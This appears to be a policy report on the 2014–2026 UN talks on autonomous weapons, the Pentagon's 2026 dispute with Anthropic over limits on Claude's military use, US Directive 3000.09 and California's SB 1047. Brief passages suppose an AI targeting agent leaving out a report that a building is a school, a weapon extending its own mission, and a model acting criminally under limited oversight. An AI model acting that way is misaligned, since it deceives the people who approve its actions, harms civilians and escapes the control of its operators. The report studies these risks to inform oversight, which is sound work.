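The parties held informal meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a group of governmental experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group agreed on guiding principles in 2019. In 2023 the parties gave it the more ambitious task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs [UNODA], 2025). The last phrase allowed governments that wanted a treaty to work on the same text as governments that opposed one. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, introduced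 a draft in 2024, and delegates revised it over the next two years.

Meanwhile the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, voted for a series of resolutions. The first passed by 152 votes to 4 in December 2023 and asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. The second led to consultations in New York in May 2025, which were open to states outside the convention. The third urged the Geneva group to complete its elements with a view to future negotiations. In a committee vote in November 2025, 156 states supported it and five opposed it, including the United States and Russia. The votes showed wide support for the process, but they could not create a treaty or compel the Geneva group to negotiate one.

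### The two-tier proposal

Many governments favour a two-tier approach, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully and regulate the rest. The main legal standard is international humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought. It requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, to avoid civilian harm excessive compared with the military gain, and to take precautions.

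The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes this body of law, wants the first tier to prohibit both unpredictable weapons, meaning those whose effects users cannot adequately foresee and limit, and weapons that target people.

The case for the first prohibition rests on existing law. A commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will hit cannot judge whether an attack is proportionate. The experts' July 2026 draft already prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects could not be anticipated and limited as the law requires. It also required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep both provisions.

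The July draft did not prohibit weapons that target people. The ICRC proposed a ban on developing or using autonomous weapons triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, which is similar to how the landmine treaty defines an anti-personnel mine. The ban would also cover weapons whose target profile (the pattern their sensors search for) represents a person.

It offered three arguments for this ban. First, attacking a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender is illegal, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat without a serious risk that a machine would fail to recognize such a soldier. Second, police might acquire the weapons, although human rights law allows them to use lethal force only as a last resort. Third, armed groups and criminals might obtain or modify them.

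For the second tier, the ICRC wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to striking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, radars and warships. A tank is much less likely to change use than a civilian bus, which can become a lawful target while it carries troops but may be full of civilians again by the time a drone reaches it.

The proposed prohibition on unpredictable weapons would depend partly on the circumstances, because a weapon may be predictable in an empty desert but not in a city. The proposed prohibition on targeting people would also forbid states to develop certain weapons because of their design, so it is closer to the system-based prohibitions that campaigners want for frontier models.

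### The elements of 4 September

The experts adopted their report late on the last night of their mandate. Its conclusions cover the definition of an autonomous weapon, limits on its use, the human role, precautions throughout the weapon's life, and responsibility for what it does.

The definition, which diplomats call a characterisation, covers a weapon system that is capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. According to a machine-made United Nations transcript, In den Bosch stated for the record before the report was adopted that the group understood the wording to depend on what a system is capable of doing, regardless of its intended purpose or primary function. The group had considered and rejected proposals based on those criteria. A naval gun that can shoot down missiles by itself would therefore appear to count, even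 if sailors normally approve each shot.

In den Bosch also explained when a human choice of target takes a system outside the definition. Suppose an officer identifies six tanks at a bridge and sends drones to destroy that formation. She has chosen a "specific group of targets", so the drones seem to fall outside the definition. If she instead tells the drones to destroy any tank in a valley, she has chosen only a category. The software decides which objects are tanks and which to attack, so the definition applies.

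A definition based on capability is unusual among the limits that governments have accepted on AI, and advocates of rules for frontier models could cite it as a precedent. But the elements do not forbid a weapon merely because it meets the definition. States may build and own such a weapon, and may use it in any way that humanitarian law allows. They might have found a broad definition much harder to accept if it had determined which weapons they had to give up.

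The prohibitions largely restate existing law. The December 2025 draft, in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), listed three kinds of forbidden use:

- using weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or cannot otherwise comply with humanitarian law;
- using weapons whose effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as that law requires;
- directing the weapons at civilians or civilian objects.

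The final report also restricts systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), which campaigns for a treaty. A government that already obeys this law would have little to change. The elements could still help settle disputes about how the law applies to a machine, but that would achieve less than getting governments to give up a weapon.

### What human control requires

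The hardest argument of the final week was about the role of humans. The December draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In den Bosch proposed changing this to "control and human judgement". Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase could suggest that a person must control a weapon continuously while it operates, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the debate. Israel argued that people can also exercise judgement earlier, when they design the system, plan the mission and decide to activate it.

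Campaigners worried that, under the new word order, control might no longer have to be human. Human Rights Watch recommended applying "human" to both nouns. Greece accepted the change, saying the rest of the paragraph made clear that humans exercise the control. Britain replied that human mechanisms are only part of what keeps a weapon lawful, and that limits built into the weapon can also carry out a commander's judgement.

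Singapore objected to a proposal that people should remain able to act on their judgement throughout a system's operation. Its delegate gave the example of an air-defence weapon that has only seconds to stop an incoming missile, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully.

The ICRC agreed that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon. It requires people to control the weapon's effects, which they can do by limiting where it operates, for how long and against what. Suppose a drone's software mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank. If the drone searches a small area for 20 minutes and encounters 40 civilian vehicles, it will make one mistake every 25 missions on average. If it searches a whole region for a day and encounters 4,000, it will make about four mistakes per mission. Nobody supervises the software in either case, but the commander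 has much more control over the effects in the first.

The draft discussed in the last week also contained measures to ensure that only a human could change a system's targets and mission parameters, and that people could deactivate or neutralise the system. These measures address a different danger, that a weapon might extend its own mission. But the ICRC pointed out that the draft set no maximum area or duration. Two governments could accept the draft and still disagree about whether a drone may search for targets for an hour or a week.

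### Turkey's reservations

Turkey agreed to join the consensus but recorded a long list of reservations before the report's adoption. The most important concerned the word "must", which appears in several paragraphs. Turkey understood it to reflect states' existing obligations and to apply to each state only as far as its own treaties require. Turkey has not joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that sets out many modern rules on attacks and requires states to review new weapons. It did not want its agreement to suggest that those rules bind it anyway as customary law.

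It also stated that:

- "control and human judgement" creates no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and does not require constant direct control;
- a system may still act autonomously within mission parameters that a human has authorised, for example to navigate or protect itself;
- the group's work should not become the basis for a legally binding instrument;
- nothing in the report restricts legitimate research or industry, or requires states to share source code or training data.

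The reservations show that a government could accept the elements and give up little. Turkey interpreted sentences containing "must" as adding nothing to its existing obligations. Even states that were friendlier to a treaty stressed that the text was not one. According to the United Nations transcript for 3 September, France reminded delegates that they had no mandate to negotiate a treaty and said it could live with the text.

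Turkey's last point would also make compliance hard to check. The December draft encouraged governments to share how they review weapons, but only voluntarily and subject to national security and commercial secrecy. It otherwise relied on each state to test its own weapons, investigate incidents and punish offenders, and it provided for no inspectors.

### What the negotiators dropped

The table compares the December 2025 draft with the September 2026 outcome, as In den Bosch, Turkey and Human Rights Watch described it.

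| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture, stockpiling and transfer | States "shall refrain" if a weapon cannot be used lawfully | No such paragraph |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account | No reference |
| Human role | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Control and human judgement |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | No reference |
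| Predictability and explainability | No explicit requirement | No explicit requirement, after one appeared in the July draft |
| Legal reviews of weapons | States "should" conduct them | States "must", subject to Turkey's reservation |

The first row matters most as a precedent for frontier AI because it concerns a limit on having a system as well as on using it. Under the December draft, states were not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that could not be used lawfully. They could keep a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures, but had to destroy those afterwards.

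In den Bosch removed the paragraph on 3 September. He explained that some delegations could not accept "shall", because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken states' existing obligations. He suggested that the matter could return in later negotiations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion but did not block the text.

More cuts followed, and Human Rights Watch blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. Austria later complained that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. The United States had told delegates on 3 September that its remaining concerns were mainly technical, about whether the draft stated the law correctly.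 But correcting how a draft states the law can change what it requires. For instance, a government that believes explainability is not a legal duty would see removing the word as a correction, even if others saw it as a loss.

Accounts differ on which law the text covers. Human Rights Watch reports that it now covers only humanitarian law, whereas earlier drafts covered all international law. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that control and human judgement must ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", which is arguably broader than humanitarian law because some human rights law continues to apply in war.

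The wording on predictability also needs to be compared over a longer period than July to September, because the December draft did not contain it. The final text is therefore no weaker than that draft on this point. In den Bosch described something like a replacement, a requirement that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect. This could still rule out a weapon that nobody understands, but it gives testers less to measure than a requirement for reliability or traceability would.

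Despite the cuts, the text was the first on this subject to set out so many elements with the agreement of the United States, Russia and China. In den Bosch called it "a monumental result". Austria thought it fell well below expectations but was still a solid basis for negotiations, and warned that another mandate only for discussion would solve nothing.

### The November review conference

The parties met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 for a review conference, which could authorise negotiations on a protocol. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had called for a binding agreement by the end of 2026. In den Bosch had said in March that this deadline would realistically be missed, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint.

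Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating a legally binding protocol and finishing it within a year. The United States preferred non-binding norms to immediate treaty prohibitions, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

Russia had told the preparatory meeting that it wanted the expert group to remain "a forum for discussions". It saw no convincing case for new prohibitions and thought each state should choose its own methods of control. Jurist reports that Russia also raised procedural objections at the conference.

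Several governments had taken more flexible positions. At the preparatory meeting, Britain asked for a mandate that could win broad support and China asked for one that was mutually acceptable, but neither specifically asked for treaty negotiations. Peru's ambassador, who chaired the committee responsible for autonomous weapons, had to look for common ground between these positions.

The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November after an all-night session. The parties asked the expert group to draft an instrument "by consensus" during 2027 and 2028. They will decide after the drafting whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

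Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, and his government called the outcome a "significant step forward". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass could look half full or half empty. According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian reported that talks on a treaty mandate had collapsed. The Associated Press wrote that efforts to set firm rules "ran aground" in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), published by ABC News.

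The optimists can point out that the group, which until September was formulating elements of an instrument, must now draft the instrument itself. The work has an end date, and a binding protocol remains possible. The United States and Russia could have blocked even this, but did not.

The pessimists can point out that the parties did not agree to negotiate a treaty, as the seven states had requested, and that a voluntary document would fulfil the new mandate. The ICRC regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Beatrice Fihn, who founded the advocacy group Lex International, described the decision as "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

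The attempt to start treaty negotiations collapsed, but the broader talks will continue. Reports differ about who was responsible for the collapse. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) names Russia as the state that blocked formal negotiations, while Jurist attributes the failure to opposition from major powers, including Russia and the United States.

Leaving the legal form open may make the next two years of talks harder. A government that does not want a binding protocol has a reason to resist strong wording from the start, in case the text later becomes one. Or it may accept strong wording and then insist that the document be voluntary. Either way, it can wait until 2028 to use its veto.

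### How many states want a treaty

Campaigners and journalists have published several counts of supporting states, which measure different things.

| Count | Date | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Over 70 states, 66 of them parties | August 2026 | Readiness to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft |
| 76 states, 70 of them parties | September 2026 | Support for moving to negotiations on binding rules |
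| 98 states | November 2026 | Support for a binding instrument, or openness to negotiating one |
| 156 states | November 2025 | Votes in committee for a non-binding General Assembly resolution |

The first figure comes from Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, and the second from Human Rights Watch. Between the two, the number of supportive parties rose by four, to about 55% of the convention's members. The increase to 98 is less informative because the later count also includes states that were merely open to a treaty. According to Jurist, that count also comes from Stop Killer Robots.

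A majority of 70 parties has no more power than a minority of 20 when one objection can stop a proposal. The counts also give every state equal weight, although a government with no autonomous weapons gives up little by supporting a ban. They are good evidence that most governments would welcome a treaty, but they provide very little evidence about whether the main military powers would join one.

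### Why states that field such weapons resist

Autonomous weapons are useful when an enemy jams the radio link between a drone and its operator, when an attack is too fast for a person to respond, or when an army has more drones than pilots. Armed forces that have invested in these advantages do not want to give them up, especially if they cannot verify that a rival has done the same. During the talks, several European countries were leaving the landmine treaty because they felt threatened by Russia.

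The official objections are mostly legal. The United States has argued that existing humanitarian law does not require "human control" and that such a standard could unnecessarily restrict legitimate military capabilities. In March 2026 its delegates proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). Russia argues that autonomous weapons could make war less harmful to civilians. This is possible, since a machine does not panic and may aim more accurately than a frightened soldier. But it would justify permitting the weapons shown to reduce harm, not leaving all autonomous weapons without specific rules.

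Supporters reply that restrictions need not reduce any military advantage. The ICRC told delegates that the proposed measures reflect what armed forces already do with any weapon, including existing autonomous ones. Commanders have their own reasons to want weapons that stay in the assigned area and do not attack friendly troops. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people also would not stop Singapore from shooting down missiles, because missiles are objects and military by nature.

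The reply is convincing for air defence but less so for infantry. A drone that can find soldiers in a trench after losing its radio link would give an army a real advantage, and the ICRC's ban would take it away. Governments might still give up that advantage if they decide that the risk to wounded and surrendering soldiers outweighs it.

These rules may also be a weak precedent for limits on frontier AI. If armed forces lose nothing by accepting the restrictions, as supporters argue, a government's acceptance would not show that it would give up a frontier capability it valued. A ban on weapons that target people would be better evidence, but the experts left it out.

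### A frontier model inside a targeting system

Suppose an army connects a frontier model to its drones, satellites and intelligence reports. The model suggests targets, and a drone can strike a target only after an officer approves it. This system is probably outside the definition in the September elements, because a human intervenes in selecting the target.

The model may still have made most of the important choices. BABL AI's *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, a company's commentary on a research paper, describes how an AI agent can decide which data to show, which sensors to rely on and how to interpret a commander's aims. If the agent leaves out a report that the building is a school, the officer's approval does not protect the children inside. The general rules of humanitarian law still apply to the attack, but the specific measures for autonomous weapons may not.

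If the army adds a mode in which the system attacks without approval, the system can do all three tasks and meets the definition. The frontier model would be one of its technological components. The army would have to ensure control and human judgement, limit the system's effects and review its legality. These duties would fall on the state and would not stop the developer from training the model or selling it to other customers.

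The Geneva talks dropped explicit requirements for explainability and traceability. Explainability would be hard for a frontier model to meet, because researchers often cannot establish why it produced a particular answer. Traceability might have required an army to keep a record of the data and instructions behind each target. Without these requirements, an army could rely more heavily on tests of how the whole system performs.

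Updates to the model create another problem, because a developer may replace a frontier model every few months, and the new version may make different mistakes even if the drones and the officer's screen stay the same. Under the December draft, states should review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or attacks targets. Read strictly, this would have required a new review each time the army adopted a new version. But the state would have conducted the review itself and would not have had to show anyone the results.

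The elements could therefore restrict how an army uses a frontier model in a weapon, but they do not limit the model's general abilities. They also apply only to armed conflict. The convention would not cover a police force that put the same model in an armed drone, or an intelligence agency that used it to choose people to arrest.

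## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use

While governments have been negotiating limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried to hold its own government to such a limit by contract. It would not let the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use the models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department insisted on being able to use them for any lawful purpose, and in February 2026 it began to shut the company out of military work.

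### How the talks broke down

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, on looser terms than ordinary customers. By January 2026 those terms allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The two prohibitions had applied throughout, and the Pentagon had still given Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

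Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the written prohibitions. It could not see what the military asked Claude to do or block a forbidden use, so it relied on the department to comply, or on someone to tell the company about a violation.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to remove every restriction on use. The company agreed to drop most of them but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into all the department's AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept.

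Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. As an alternative, he threatened to obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused to drop the restrictions and pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, because they treated Anthropic as a danger and Claude as essential.

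### The company's argument

Amodei gave a different reason for each limit. He objected to fully autonomous weapons on practical and possibly temporary grounds. He accepted that they "may prove critical" to national defence, but said that current frontier models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human, and that using them this way would endanger both American troops and civilians. He said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer to work together on making the models more reliable.

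He argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. The American government can buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI can combine millions of these records, each of which reveals little on its own, into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

Labour costs once limited this kind of surveillance. Suppose an analyst needs an hour to assemble one person's profile from purchased data. Profiling 250 million adults would take 125,000 analysts a year. If a model could do the same work for ten cents a person, profiling them all would cost $25 million. No law would have changed, so a contract that allowed all lawful uses would allow this one unless a court found it unconstitutional.

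### The department's argument

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The argument behind this accusation is that voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws, and courts can punish officials who break them, whereas nobody elected Amodei. On this view, a company that dislikes the law on surveillance should lobby Congress to change it, like any other company. Hegseth also told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised these concerns.

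Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, also objected on practical grounds. He said that at a meeting in December 2025 the company's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception. He argued that an officer under missile attack could not wait for a supplier to answer the phone. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. News reports linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Before the Pentagon took any action, Amodei told it that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

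*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a pro-Trump think tank, similarly argued that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. For example, a commander might plan an attack around Claude and then discover that Anthropic reads the contract differently.

The department is right that a supplier should not run military operations. But Anthropic had asked to rule out two uses in advance, which is more like an aircraft maker specifying a maximum speed than vetoing individual flights. The comparison fits weapons better than surveillance, because the company's objection to surveillance was mostly about civil liberties, and a government has more reason to resist a supplier's politics than its engineering advice. In either case, the Pentagon could have bought models from another company, and Amodei had repeatedly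 offered to help it switch.

The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the limits were a shallow commitment that would have required the department to give up nothing it wanted at the time, and it refused them because of who was asking or because it wanted to be free to change its mind.

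### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Whether a fully autonomous weapon counts as a lawful use depends partly on Pentagon policy. Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not define "appropriate", and American officials have explained that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation. A person need not approve each target and can instead decide when, where and why to use the weapon, provided the weapon then stays within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further instructions from the operator.

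The directive also requires some weapons to get extra approval from senior civilian officials and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before the military fields them.

| Weapon | Extra review? |
|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on a target an operator has chosen | No |
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while its crew supervises | No |
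| Autonomous system that disables equipment by non-lethal, non-physical means | No |
| Drone that searches for vehicles and attacks them without further approval | Yes |

The reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon has passed realistic tests and complies with the law of war. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023. Officials called the update "a clarification, not a major change", according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). The revision lengthened the text from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart of the decisions officials must make and a working group to oversee them. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible, told Breaking Defense that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Some of the department's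 leaders had nevertheless treated the review as a barrier to autonomous weapons, according to Lawfare, so it may have discouraged projects that it would have allowed.

Anthropic's limit was therefore much stricter than American policy. The Pentagon could in principle put Claude in a drone that chooses its own targets and field it once it passed the review. Anthropic would have ruled this out no matter how well the drone was reviewed. The directive also contains no specific testing protocols for AI, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

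The Pentagon can also change the directive easily, because it is the department's own policy. On 5 June 2026, Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to rewrite it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The rewrite was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) warned in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has since finished the rewrite.

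Meanwhile the military is expanding its use of such weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn and that an internal memo of 30 November set a goal for it to begin operating by October 2027.

### The blacklist and the replacement

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before Hegseth's deadline had passed, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it, even business unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

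The justification was a four-page memo dated 2 March, in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. The company presented evidence that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it, and the government did not rebut this. The government's lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

The government's conduct was hard to reconcile with either fear. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and told him "we are very close here". In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model the company was offering for cyber defence. According to news reports, the National Security Agency had started using the model.

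OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. According to the extract it published, the department could use its models for all lawful purposes. The agreement barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy required human control. After criticism, OpenAI added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Amodei called the agreement's protections "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo.

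He had a commercial reason to disparage a rival, but the weapons clause is indeed weaker than the one the Pentagon rejected. The clause depends on department policy, so the Pentagon could loosen it by rewriting Directive 3000.09, without changing the contract. Anthropic's prohibition would not have depended on the directive.

Less is publicly known about the terms Google and xAI accepted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes close ties between the military and all four developers, including Anthropic, based on records obtained through a lawsuit. Amodei himself said that the military used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

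### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws, and only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review decisions under one of them. The courts reached opposite results.

| | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement statute that Congress passed in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
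| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function |
| Early ruling | Blocked the measures in March | Refused in April to suspend the exclusion |
| Final ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, 27 August | For the government, 2–1, 25 September |
| Why the government acted | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |

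In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She also held that Hegseth had no authority to make contractors boycott the company. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its claim that it could not trust Anthropic. But Lin stressed that the Pentagon could choose its own supplier, so she did not order it to accept the two limits or keep buying Claude.

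The D.C. Circuit's majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes what each new version of Claude will do, so it could deny the military a function it wants. The majority needed no evidence of bad intentions, writing that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports. The Pentagon could not avoid the problem by keeping an old version, because it needs up-to-date models.

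At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic had cited much the same fact in arguing against putting Claude in autonomous weapons. The judges treated unpredictability as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic, although the concern applies equally to the models that replaced Claude.

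Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the 2018 law concerns deliberate subversion, not a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. This pressure may be the ruling's most important effect on other developers. Anthropic told the California court that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, and few companies could risk such a loss to keep a clause they cannot enforce.

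Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant it, because since 2018 the court has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the government.

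For now, the exclusion under the 2018 law stands despite Anthropic's victory in California. A win on appeal might come too late to restore the business, because the Pentagon has been replacing Claude. In September it expected to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

### What Congress has done

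Hegseth argued that elected officials should decide the limits. Congress could do so by law, but it has mostly asked for information instead. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09. The following year's act requires annual reports on the autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys, but neither act prevents it from fielding them.

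In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would turn limits much like Anthropic's into law. It would prohibit the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation, and from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or to launch nuclear weapons. Congress does not appear to have passed it.

The Arms Control Association reported that a Senate panel later approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. That vote is a better sign of support than one senator's bill, but to become law, the rules would still have to pass both houses in the same form. Trump, who had just ordered the Pentagon to rewrite its own policy, would then have to sign them, or Congress would have to override his veto. It is unclear whether the rules got through those stages.

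A statute would answer the Pentagon's main objection, because elected politicians would have set the limit and it would apply whichever company supplied the model. The objection that China might field the same weapons without such a limit would remain.

### A supplier's terms and a rival's promise

The Pentagon's refusal is weak evidence that the United States would also reject a treaty limiting military AI, because under a treaty it would give up a weapon in return for China or Russia giving up the same one. Anthropic's terms would have restricted American forces but not their rivals. A government could sensibly refuse those terms and still accept a mutual ban, provided it could check that the other side was complying.

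A treaty would also be the government's own decision, with the Senate's consent, so Hegseth's complaint about unelected executives would not apply. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent announced an understanding on military AI. It is far vaguer than Anthropic's clause, but it suggests the administration does not object to every limit on autonomy.

Still, the dispute is some evidence that the United States would not willingly accept limits. The Pentagon gave up a model that Hegseth credited with "exquisite capabilities" rather than rule out two uses it claimed not to want. Its delegates in Geneva have also resisted a legal standard of human control. A government that values its freedom of action this highly would probably be reluctant to accept a binding treaty too, since a treaty is harder to get out of than a supplier's contract.

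The dispute shows less about limits on frontier models themselves. Anthropic never proposed to stop building more capable models, and the Pentagon wanted access to the best available. The company's refusal also did not keep frontier AI out of the two uses. Once OpenAI had signed, the Pentagon's own policy and the law mattered more than Anthropic's terms.

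## American attempts to bar the release of dangerous models

The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on Anthropic's models, but on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department made the company withdraw its two newest, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which did not return until 1 July. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement that has developed since then a de facto licensing system and notes that the government has not published the framework behind it. Legislators in California and New York had earlier tried to bar the release of dangerous models by statute, but neither ban survived.

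### California's SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. By the usual estimate, a model with one trillion parameters passes the compute threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. This compute threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes a systemic risk. The bill also covered developers that fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

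The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which it defined as:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carries out or gives precise instructions for;
- the same level of harm from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
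- other harms of comparable severity.

Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

SB 1047 would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer also could not have used the model in its own business, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. It could still have trained and studied the model, but would have had to take reasonable care not to produce a dangerous one. The bill was therefore a system-based prohibition on releasing and running models, but not on building them.

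The bill did not specify how much risk was unreasonable. American courts sometimes decide this by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent. If a filter costs $1 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a $10 billion catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000, the expected annual loss falls from $10 million to $2 million, so releasing the model without the filter looks unreasonable. In practice, nobody knows these probabilities. The bill also told courts to consider, among other things, whether a developer's safety protocol was worse than those of its competitors, which would have helped a careless developer if its competitors were careless too.

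The attorney general could ask a court to stop a violation. Fines were available only if the violation caused harm or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. They could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. If that computing cost $200 million, the maximum fine would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. The bill also required developers to undergo annual outside audits and to be able to shut a model down. Its requirements did not apply where they strictly conflicted with a federal contract.

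### Newsom's veto

The state Senate first approved the bill by 32 votes to 1, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). By August, OpenAI, Google and Meta had publicly opposed it, and the final votes were closer, at 48–16 in the Assembly and 30–9 in the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. An override would have required two-thirds of each house. The bill had passed the Senate by that margin, but its 48 votes in the Assembly were six short.

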